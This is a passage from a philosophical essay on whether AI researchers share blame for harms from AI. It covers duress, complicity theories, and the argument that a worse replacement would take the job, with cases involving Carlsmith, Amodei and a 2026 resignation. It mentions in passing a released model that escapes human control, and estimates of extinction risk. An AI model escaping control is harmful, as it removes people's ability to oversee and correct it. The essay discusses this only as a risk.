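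The Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague sentenced Erdemovic to ten years in prison, and he appealed. On 7 October 1997 the appeal judges ruled three to two that duress, meaning a threat to life or limb, is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997), the tribunal's press release, summarises their reasons. Judges McDonald and Vohrah found no settled international rule, because national legal systems disagree, so they decided partly by considering what the law should encourage. They wanted to protect the weak in wartime, feared that commanders could win immunity for their men by threatening them, and thought that a soldier should resist threats to his life more firmly than a civilian. A court could still reduce the sentence because of the threat, in some cases to nothing.

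Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, disagreed "radically" with the majority on this point. He surveyed earlier war crimes cases and concluded that international law had no special rule excluding killing from the defence of duress. He therefore argued that the general rule on duress should apply, under strict conditions, and that a court should try Erdemović to find out whether he met them.

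Judge Stephen, who agreed with Cassese on duress, relied directly on the fact that the victims would have died anyway. English law traditionally rejects duress as a defence to murder because a person ought to die rather than kill an innocent person. Stephen pointed out that this assumes a choice between two lives, but Erdemović, by his own account, could choose only whether he would die as well.

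I find Stephen's argument persuasive, but he uses the claim that others would have killed the prisoners anyway only as a reason to allow the defence of duress. If Erdemović had volunteered for the firing squad for extra pay, the prisoners would have been just as certain to die, but Stephen's reasoning would not have excused him.

A salaried AI researcher is much closer to the volunteer. She can resign, though she would usually lose a well-paid job. Cassese's notes include the French case of Paul Touvier, an official of the wartime Militia who claimed that German pressure had left him no choice. In 1993 a court in Versailles replied that he had freely chosen an occupation that by its nature involved regular cooperation with the Gestapo. Building AI is nothing like working for the Militia, but in milder cases too, pressure that comes with a job is a weaker excuse for someone who chose the job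 knowing what it involved.

Some researchers face real pressure to stay in their jobs, for instance because they would lose the right to live in the country if they resigned. That pressure may reduce their blame, but it would reduce it just as much if nobody else could do their work.

### Credit for what others would have done

If replaceability cancels blame, it should also cancel credit, yet science routinely honours people whose discoveries others made at about the same time. Jack Kilby won a Nobel Prize in 2000 for his part in inventing the integrated circuit, and in 2024 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave its first Test of Time award to Kingma and Welling for the variational autoencoder.

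Frankfurt's argument supports this practice. He wrote that it would be as unreasonable to withhold praise from Jones as to excuse him, since Black played no part in either case. Similarly, according to *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that everyone who votes for the winner of an election helps cause the victory, even if their vote wasn't needed, and deserves moral credit if the winner is good. The post accepts that such votes are causes but doubts that this matters morally. Someone who shares that doubt can consistently reject both the credit and the blame, but a researcher can't consistently accept a prize for inventing a method and then, when criminals start using it, say that somebody else would have invented it.

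She could reply that prizes reward skill and encourage people to publish quickly, and that a discoverer can deserve one without having foreseen any of the consequences. So a prizewinner may be able to keep the prize and reject the blame, but only by pleading ignorance of the risks, which was Hinton's other defence.

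## Complicity and taking part in what a group does

Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values measure how far an outcome depended on each person. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, starts instead from what a person chooses to join. On his view, a researcher can be complicit in a harm, meaning responsible for a wrong that others carry out, even if her own work made no difference to it. So she could be complicit even if someone else would have done the same work.

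### The bomber crews over Dresden

Kutz's main example in his book *Complicity* (2000) is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which hundreds of planes set fires that merged into a firestorm. A commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died, though philosophers who discuss the raid usually give 35,000. The city would have burned just the same with one plane fewer, so each airman could say that his bombs changed nothing.

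Kutz's complicity principle rules out this defence. A person is accountable for what others do if he intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. He is accountable for everything they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Levine, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*).

Taking part requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes as an individual intention with a collective content. A navigator who plots the course to Dresden intends to do his part in the raid, while a shopkeeper who once sold him a map of Germany had no such intention. The navigator can have this intention even if he dreads the burning of the city and flies only because of his orders.

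In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz treats this intention as a threshold that determines whether the airmen have to answer for the firestorm, but not how much blame they deserve. As Levine explains the view, they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who spent the war at home in Iowa owes none of this. An airman who said he didn't care what happened, because he had no effect on the number of dead, would be morally defective.

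We have a further reason to hold individuals accountable for what a group does. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, observes that genocide seems to be a different wrong from the murders that make it up, and that no single killer is guilty of it. If we judged each killer only for his own murders, nobody would answer for the genocide.

### Whether complicity needs a causal contribution

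The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed with Kutz about causation. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. If I pay a hitman, I help to cause the death through him, so he is the killer and I am an accomplice. If I lend a burglar a crowbar, I am complicit only if it helps him. If he leaves it in the van, I have tried and failed to assist him, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

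Gardner rejects the excuse too, although this view might seem to favour it. He considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the weapons if he doesn't, and grants that a rival might deliver the same arms on the same day at the same price. Gardner replies that the dealer has added his own deals and removed his rival's. The two don't cancel out, because the dealer has to justify only his own deals. He may justify them by pointing to the deals he prevented, but only if he sold arms *in order to* prevent them. A dealer who sells arms for the money can't use this justification. Frankfurt's argument led to the same result for a researcher who would have taken her job anyway.

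Suppose a murderer is wearing a green shirt and I give him a red one. He now commits the murder in red instead of green, but Kutz (2007) thinks I have made no real causal difference to the killing. *Causeless complicity* therefore argues that it is enough for complicity if the help *could* have made a difference.

One of Kutz's cases comes from Alabama in 1894. The Skelton brothers set out to kill a man named Ross, and someone telegraphed him a warning. Judge Tally, the brothers' relative by marriage, wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The court held that a helper is guilty if he deprives the victim of "a single chance of life", even if the victim would probably have died anyway. Kutz adds a variation in which Tally hands the brothers a spare rifle in case theirs jam. If theirs work, the spare contributes nothing to the death, but Tally is still an accomplice.

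Kutz is mainly concerned with US government lawyers who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote memoranda that gave legal cover for abusive interrogations. Kutz thinks that many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memoranda, but that the lawyers were complicit because their advice could have made a difference. Like AI researchers, they were salaried experts whose employer would probably have gone ahead without them. But the lawyers gave cover to the very acts that made the policy wrong, whereas few AI researchers work on anything meant to hurt people.

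To explain why someone should be punished for help that had no effect, Kutz argues that causation matters in deciding which *kinds* of help the law should forbid. Once a kind of help is forbidden because it tends to make crimes easier, prosecutors need not show that it did so in each case. Similarly, a driver who races past a school is guilty of speeding even if no child was near the road.

The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about help that nobody used, such as the spare rifle. Kutz agrees that if a burglar uses my tools, I contributed causally to that burglary, even if he would otherwise have committed a similar one. A causal requirement can also be quite easy to meet. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. All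 five people pushing the stalled car therefore count, since each is a necessary member of some group of three that could move it. By the same test, each plane helped to cause the firestorm.

A researcher whose method is part of a finished model will find it hard to deny that she contributed to what the model does. The dispute between Gardner and Kutz matters more to a researcher whose method her company tested and then dropped. On Gardner's view she contributed nothing to the model, while on Kutz's she still took part in building it.

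### What makes complicity worse

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a position between these two in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, treating complicity as a matter of degree. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or potentially causal. Members of a gang who rob a bank together are more than complicit, because their acts make up the robbery, while someone who only forgives a robbery after it is completely over is less than complicit, because forgiving it contributes nothing to it.

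Blame for complicity depends on four things, which *What is complicity?* combines in a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for contributing, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act they helped was wrong. B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. None of these has a unit, so the formula shows only how the factors interact. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so deserves no blame. Someone who doesn't share the robbers' purpose may still deserve blame under the first part of the formula. If the second part is taken literally, a person who sympathises with the robbers but never helps them would also deserve blame, so it should apply only to people who contributed.

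The formula separates how bad an act is from how much blame a person deserves for it. In one case from *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, georgia15's notes on the book, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acts under duress.

Several factors determine the size of a contribution. The examples here apply them to AI:

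| Factor | The contribution counts for more if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | It is necessary on most of the likely routes to the wrong | Only one team can stop a training run from failing |
| Proximity | Few choices or accidents lie between it and the wrong | A manager approves the release of a dangerous model |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo it | A company publishes all of a model's parameters |
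| Timing | It comes beforehand, or encourages the next wrong | An investor rewards one reckless release and so invites another |
| Planning role | The person helped to make the plan | A director decides what to build |
| Responsiveness | The person adjusts their work to make the plan succeed | An engineer repairs a failing run without being asked |

Lepora and Goodin deal with replaceable contributors mainly through centrality. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's model will cause a disaster. On routes to disaster that account for 18 of those 20 percentage points, the developers don't need Nadia, either because somebody else finds her method or because they can do without it. On the routes that account for the other 2 points, they need her. Her centrality is 2/20, or one tenth. It falls as she becomes more likely to be replaceable, but it reaches zero only if nobody needs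 her on any realistic route.

They calculate centrality from what people could expect beforehand, not from how things turned out. georgia15 reports that if four members of a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment, each shot was "potentially essential", because the other three guns might have jammed. The same is true of a back-up assassin who never has to fire. Being replaceable therefore reduces a person's blame but almost never removes it entirely.

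A small contribution doesn't guarantee low blame either, because the formula multiplies contribution by the badness of the wrong. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes the book's example of a postman who delivered mail for the Nazis. His contribution to the Holocaust was tiny, but the Holocaust was so bad that his blame might be quite high.

This can demand too much. If the harm is human extinction, B is so large that even the cook in a laboratory's canteen could get a high score for blame under the formula. The formula also has to account for how likely the harm is. Nadia's centrality would still be one tenth if the chance of disaster were 0.02 per cent instead of 20 per cent, because centrality is only a share. B should therefore measure how bad it is to *risk* the disaster, which lowers the cook's score a thousandfold in the safer case. The cook may still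 object to his score in the more dangerous case, and the best answer is probably that he had little reason to know what the company was risking.

### A researcher at a frontier lab

Leila trains models at a frontier lab. She and hundreds of colleagues clearly share a project, since they are building one model and she fits her work to theirs. She intends to do her part even if she is there only for the money and finds the company's mission silly. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers another reason to count such people as complicit: a professional role can depend on the principles of the organisation that created it. If Leila's job exists only because her employer set out to build the most capable models, she can't easily dissociate herself from that aim while doing the job.

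It is harder to say whether the harm belongs to the project, because the Dresden raid was meant to burn the city, while no frontier lab is trying to cause a catastrophe. But Kutz's principle covers harm that a group causes as well as wrongs that it intends. A crew that bombs a railway yard and also flattens the street beside it has done both. If Leila's company releases a model that escapes human control, she has taken part in causing whatever damage follows.

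The company may also have acted wrongly before any damage occurs. If it knew that the model might kill people and deliberately ran that risk without a good enough reason, it did wrong, and Leila took part in that wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a fraudster instead uses the model to rob pensioners, the fraudster commits the robbery and the company is at most an accomplice. Leila's share is in the company's decision to supply a tool with weak safeguards.

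Leila can hardly claim not to know the risks, but she doesn't know that any harm will come. In British criminal law, according to Kutz, an accomplice must at least know that their act will tend to help the crime, while the usual American rule requires them to want to help it. Leila would be reckless at most. Kutz sees strong arguments against punishing reckless accomplices. But in discussing the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he adds that if there is a case for doing so, it applies where the risks are extremely serious and the people involved are well aware of them.

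Leila's moral position therefore depends mostly on whether her company is right to take the risks it does. If it is, there is no wrong for her to be complicit in. If it isn't, none of the three accounts would clear her, though on Lepora and Goodin's account she may be less to blame because another engineer would have taken her job.

### An academic who publishes a better optimizer

Omar, a university researcher, publishes an optimizer that makes training cheaper. A frontier lab downloads it a month later. He shares no project with the lab and doesn't know anyone there. He means to contribute to science, but that aim is too vague to make him a participant in whatever people later do with his work. Kutz's principle therefore doesn't apply to him the way it does to Leila.

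The causal accounts do apply, because if the lab uses Omar's optimizer to train a dangerous model, he has contributed to what the lab does. *What is complicity?* gives a similar example of a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm and so contributes to later harm, though she may not be to blame for it. In Omar's case, many other people's choices lie between his paper and any harm, and he has no part in the lab's plans, but he can't take the paper back. Whether he is to blame depends largely on what he knew, or could and should have found out, about how people would use it.

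In a 2025 *Nature* article, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how patents draw on research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They analysed more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 from a long-running conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that most of this work focused on detecting humans. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s, according to Nature Asia (2025).

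The researchers also examined a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand, partly because the field's jargon can hide what a method is for. For example, "object detection" often means detecting people. In this subset, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. Some detected faces or limbs, some detected people in daily activities such as shopping, and some analysed the places where people live and work. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, an interview about an earlier version of the study, co-author Myra Cheng said that the field's language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

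These percentages don't measure surveillance itself, since a car also has to detect pedestrians in order to brake for them. An invention may not have needed the papers its patent cites, and it may never have been built. The study therefore can't show how much harm any paper did, or whether another paper would have served just as well. But it does show that thousands of ordinary papers, most of them presumably by people who never meant to help the police or the army, can contribute to the same use. It also makes ignorance a weaker defence, because someone who publishes a new method for tracking people in video should expect surveillance companies to read it.

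Omar can predict less, because an optimizer helps to train almost any model, including one that finds tumours. He can foresee that frontier labs will adopt a good optimizer, as developers adopted Muon after the NanoGPT speedrun, but not which harms will follow. If he is to blame at all, the blame is probably light, unless he ignored a specific warning.

### A volunteer who maintains an open dataset

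Tessa spends her evenings cleaning a large public collection of text with other volunteers. Their shared project is the dataset. The companies that train models on it are not members of the project, so what they do with their models is outside it. It would be different if making the dataset itself wronged someone. If the volunteers collected private photographs without permission, they, including Tessa, would have committed the intrusion themselves, whatever anyone later trained on the photographs.

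Tessa's contribution could be the largest of the three, though as an unpaid volunteer she may seem the least involved. In Patel and Han's experiment, better training text gave bigger gains than better model recipes. She also contributes again with every update, whereas Omar's work was done when he published. Suppose she learns that a company with a record of reckless releases depends on the dataset. She can't recall the copies it already has, but she can decide whether to keep improving the parts it uses. If she starts tailoring her work to the company's requests, she begins to take part in its project, and her position becomes more like Leila's.

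### Responsibility without complicity

Omar and Tessa seem to deserve little blame, but a field made up of people like them could still do great harm. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought many injustices arise this way. The main example in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. Sandy's landlord, her employer and the city's planners all follow the normal rules, but together their actions leave her facing homelessness.

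Young thought that everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, and that searching for a culprit would miss the problem. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on, and it doesn't imply that anyone is to blame for Sandy's situation. People can usually fulfil it only by acting together, and this duty to act together is also relevant to the argument about inevitability. In her view, how much a person should do depends on their power and privilege, their interest in seeing the process change, and whether they belong to a group that could change it.

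Omar would therefore not have to regret his optimizer, but he would have to do something about his field's contribution to dangerous uses, for example by pressing his conference to review risky papers before publishing them. A famous professor would have to do more than a doctoral student. Brock reaches a similar conclusion about people who buy goods made in sweatshops. Buyers who are well off, have benefited from the exploitation and can afford to help have greater responsibilities, such as supporting fair trade.

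Young's account can seem to demand too much, since most people also contribute to injustice through their clothes, phones and housing, and nobody can campaign about everything. She left people much freedom to decide how to act, which makes the duty bearable but also easy to evade, like the loose duty that Nefsky derives from helping.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that Young blames people too little. If someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing for years, she is eventually at fault for that failure. Nussbaum seems to be right, and Young's account can accommodate her point. Omar may be blameless for publishing his optimizer in 2026 and still deserve blame in 2036 if he has ignored what became of it since.

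Maximilian Kiener's account looks backwards but doesn't require fault. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a person is "strictly answerable" for a harm if two conditions are met:

1. They caused it or contributed to it.
2. They had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Someone who is answerable for a harm owes the people harmed an explanation if they ask for one. Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would disrespect the parents if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. He should tell them what happened and what precautions he took, and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener supports this with Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when one fails to do it. For example, a father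 who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

When a self-driving car kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators, designers and owner may all have contributed. Kiener holds each of them answerable, however small their part, though a larger part may create a stronger duty to explain. He rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people join in, like slices of a pie. If two people each do enough to cause a crash, both are fully responsible.

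He treats replacements differently. Suppose Dan's settings make a car crash, but a fault in Carol's back-up software would have made it crash if they hadn't. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's software played no part. So a researcher can't avoid responsibility by pointing to a rival who would have done the same work, and the rival isn't answerable either. This improves on Parfit's smallest group, which might have included a student who had never heard of the project.

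Leila meets both of Kiener's conditions. If her model does harm, she has to be ready to explain what she worked on, what she did to make it safe, and why she thought the remaining risk was acceptable. It is less clear that Omar and Tessa meet the second condition. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks, as well as duties that depend on their role. Tessa could reasonably ask whether tidying a collection of text counts as developing AI, and if so, which of its possible harms she should guard against.

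Kiener also recognises that if thousands of people are answerable, the victims can't question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that some people can solve this problem by stepping forward to take responsibility, so that others can fairly question them. A chief executive could do this for a whole company, but the solution depends on somebody volunteering.

Someone who has lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud may feel that an explanation is not enough. Kiener replies that questioning people is also how we discover who was at fault, and that blame can follow if the questioning reveals negligence. This is a reasonable answer for frauds and car crashes, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to ask the questions. If researchers are to answer for that risk at all, they have to do so while they are taking it, and to the people who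 would die.

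## The argument that a replacement would do it worse

Suppose the people who might die because of a frontier lab's work ask one of its researchers to justify her job while there is still time. Her best answer may be the worse-replacement claim, that they are safer with her in the job because somebody more reckless would take her place if she left.

### George and the more zealous chemist

Bernard Williams gave this argument its best-known test in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts great strain on the family, especially their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't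 keen on it either, but he replies that the laboratory will continue without him. If George refuses, the post will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder than George would.

Put generally, the argument has four premises:

1. If I refuse the post, somebody else will fill it.
2. That person will be less careful than I am.
3. Once I have the post, I will actually use it better.
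4. No other moral reason forbids me to take it.

Williams attacked the fourth. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce overall, would think it obvious that George should take the post. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He connected that idea with integrity. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), explain that he saw people as having particular projects and commitments, such as a father's commitment to his own son rather than to children in general. If George has to give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever a keener chemist applies for the job, other people's plans determine what he does with his life.

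One reply is that George's integrity is self-indulgent. If he stays out, the research goes faster, and his clear conscience does not help the people the weapons may kill. Williams considered a similar reply in his other famous case, in which a captain is about to have twenty captives shot but offers to release nineteen of them if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one himself. Williams argued that calling Jim's refusal "self-indulgent squeamishness" adds no new consideration. Anyone who makes that accusation is only asking Jim to see his own feelings as a utilitarian would, as one man's discomfort weighed against nineteen lives.

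Even so, Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot. George would do much less good by taking part. Jim would save nineteen people standing in front of him, while George could only slow a research programme by working without enthusiasm, and his employer might notice and replace him. So even someone who gives integrity little weight can think that Jim should shoot and that George should turn the job down.

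### MacAskill's engineer

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, viewed such jobs much more favourably. He argued that idealistic graduates can often do the most good by earning a lot, sometimes even in industries with a bad reputation, and giving much of it away.

MacAskill's example is a graduate named Sophie. If she saves ten lives a week as a charity worker, but the next applicant would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job. MacAskill applied the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can donate her salary. Otherwise, someone else would have the job and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill thought that if the people most threatened by climate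 change knew all this, they would all ask her to take the job.

MacAskill limited the argument. He did not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Taking some jobs also changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different poor people from those her replacement would have harmed. When she does as much harm as the replacement would have, he would accept her choice only if the harm is an unintended side effect and her donations do far more good.

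MacAskill granted, for the sake of argument, that Williams was right about George, but he thought that many people are in a different position. A climate campaigner may feel that working for an oil company would betray her principles. But if her underlying commitment is to limiting climate change, and taking the job would serve that aim best, her integrity doesn't require her to refuse. Friedrich Engels did a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

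His most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler shows that working for a terrible organisation can be admirable. But he also deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, so that the German army got less from him than it would have got from anyone else. An AI researcher who followed his example would deliberately train bad models, whereas most people who claim that a replacement would do their AI work worse intend to do it well.

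### Why replacement is only partial

MacAskill assumed that somebody else would take Sophie's job and set more complicated cases aside. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that he had helped to found, sometimes made the same simplification in its early days, and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which gives three reasons why the simple subtraction can mislead:

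- The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, so the post may stay empty.
- The person who gets the offer is the top candidate and will probably do the job better than the runner-up.
- The runner-up is now free to work somewhere else.

If the work is harmful, all three count against taking the job. The second does so because a brilliant engineer on a dangerous project may do more damage than a mediocre one, even if she worries about it more. This is easy to overlook, since we usually see being good at a job as a reason to do it. 80,000 Hours added that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

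The first and third reasons together imply that accepting a job usually enlarges the field's workforce. Suppose that Maya, a cautious engineer, has an offer from an AI company. An ordinary engineer in that post would do 10 units of expected harm a year, and Maya would do 7. She would prevent 3 units of expected harm a year by accepting if the post were otherwise certain to go to an ordinary engineer who would leave the field without it.

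But suppose the company would have only an 80 per cent chance of filling the post without Maya. Suppose also that a runner-up who loses the post to her has a 25 per cent chance of taking another AI job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

| | Maya refuses | Maya accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from this post | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 7 |
| Expected harm from the runner-up's other job | 0 | 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 |
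| Total expected harm | 8 | 9 |
| Expected number of people at work | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Maya now adds one unit of harm overall by accepting, even though she is 30 per cent less harmful than her replacement. The workforce grows by 0.4 of a person, so she displaces only 0.6 of one. She therefore does 7 units of harm but prevents only 6 of the 10 that her replacement would have done. Accepting would reduce overall harm only if she did less than 6 units, which is 60 per cent of what the replacement would do.

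In real cases, the runner-up may leave a job that a third person then fills. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement for ignoring this chain. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference website, economists account for the whole chain by estimating the "elasticity" of labour, which measures how strongly hiring and job-seeking respond to pay. Suppose that when pay falls by 1 per cent, companies hire 1 per cent more researchers and 1.5 per cent of researchers leave for other work. If one more person enters the field, pay falls slightly until new jobs and departures together make room for her. These occur in the ratio of 1 to 1.5, so the field grows by 1/2.5, or 0.4 of a person, as in Maya's case. If researchers hardly ever leave over pay, the field grows by almost a whole person.

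The calculation is different if the job itself does good. Suppose Maya would build safety tests that prevent more harm than the rest of her work causes. She should then take the job even if nobody else wants it, so she does not need to argue that a replacement would do it worse. An equally good runner-up would weaken her case, as with Sophie's charity job. It is hard to know whether a job does more good than harm, since safety work can also make a product more useful, as Paul Christiano's work on RLHF did.

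### Carlsmith and Amodei on building AI carefully

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to help Anthropic design Claude's character. His support for the worse-replacement claim is unusual because he conceded so much to the other side. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of AI Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thought that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a disaster, and that no company had an adequate plan for preventing it.

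Carlsmith also thought that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, do not currently justify the risk. He thought the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway. He added in a footnote that people can use this reasoning badly, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and that they want to be part of the action.

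He joined partly because he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. An AI company can study the most advanced models, publish safety research on them, set an example to the industry and back good regulation. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned that this thought experiment could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, and some of them might be working on safety at other companies, for governments or in non-profits.

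Carlsmith accepted that someone who joins an organisation should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it already does. If the organisation does harm, so will the new employee, unless their own work does enough to counteract it. He thought some people managed this, including some at companies he trusted less than Anthropic. His own job seems to be one that might do good regardless of who else wants it. One commenter replied that he had overlooked working against such companies, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. This is a fair challenge to the usual worse-replacement claim, because joining may be better than staying at home but worse than the best other job.

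Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this argument to a whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices and isn't fixed. How easily criminals can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that a company that made the right choices could make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

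George could affect only his own laboratory's work, but Amodei expects to change what his rivals do. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and attracts talented people by behaving responsibly, which pressures its competitors to do the same. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If this is right, Anthropic may do good far beyond its own models. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and his examples don't show how much the rivals' models improved.

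He acknowledged that a leading company can do more to make others improve, but that its lead also speeds up the field. By November 2026 he thought the industry needed to slow down, though he still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable.

The first premise is also weaker when someone founds a company than when they take a job. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI could fill their old posts, and the founders then created many new ones at a competing company. They added a lab to the field rather than replacing a less careful one. To justify that by its effects, they would have to show that Anthropic's influence on other companies and the safety work it makes possible outweigh the extra speed it adds to AI development.

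### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly", so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He called accepting the race on these terms a "hubristic gamble". Coxon argued that anyone who tries to make superintelligence safe in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better path. He thought one might exist, since recent accidents had made agreements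 between American labs more feasible.

He had little time to observe Anthropic from the inside. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) says reports of how long he worked there range from six weeks to four months. But two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic largely confirmed what he had said about the risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both of them.

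Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

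Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. He said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. According to Marks, companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Only the fear of competitors supports the claim that a replacement would do it worse, since a company that wants the revenue would have a reason to continue even if all its rivals acted responsibly.

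Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is grave but made opposite choices, perhaps partly because their jobs differed. Hubinger works on making models safe, and a less capable successor would probably do that worse. Coxon was helping to make models more capable. A careful person in that job has fewer ways to do good, apart from working more slowly, as George might have done.

Leaving can also have effects beyond changing who does the work. Williams doubted that George's refusal would influence anyone, because hardly anyone would hear about it and other chemists had probably made up their minds. Coxon's first post reached 169 million views within days, according to paddo, and Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". It is much less clear whether this changed anything at the labs. Paddo thinks Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since he accepted Coxon's account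 of the danger but not the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### When every lab reasons this way

A lab's presence reduces the risk only if the lab is more careful than whoever would get its staff, customers and investment if it closed. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but several can still meet this condition. Together, those labs can still make the world more dangerous.

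Suppose three labs are building advanced AI and the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent. If any one closed, the other two would take over its customers but abandon its safety research, and the chance would rise to 12 per cent. If all three stopped, it would fall to 1 per cent. Each lab can truthfully say the world is safer with it than without it, although together they add ten percentage points to the risk.

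This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Some theorists conclude that a lab should stop, because it should follow the policy it would want every lab to follow. Carlsmith answered that some participants say they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so one lab's restraint would not get them to stop. If he is right about those participants, it may be a mistake for Anthropic to close on its own. That alone would not justify going at full speed or neglecting proposals to slow down jointly, and Carlsmith wants the company to support the right ones.

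### Whether careful people stay careful

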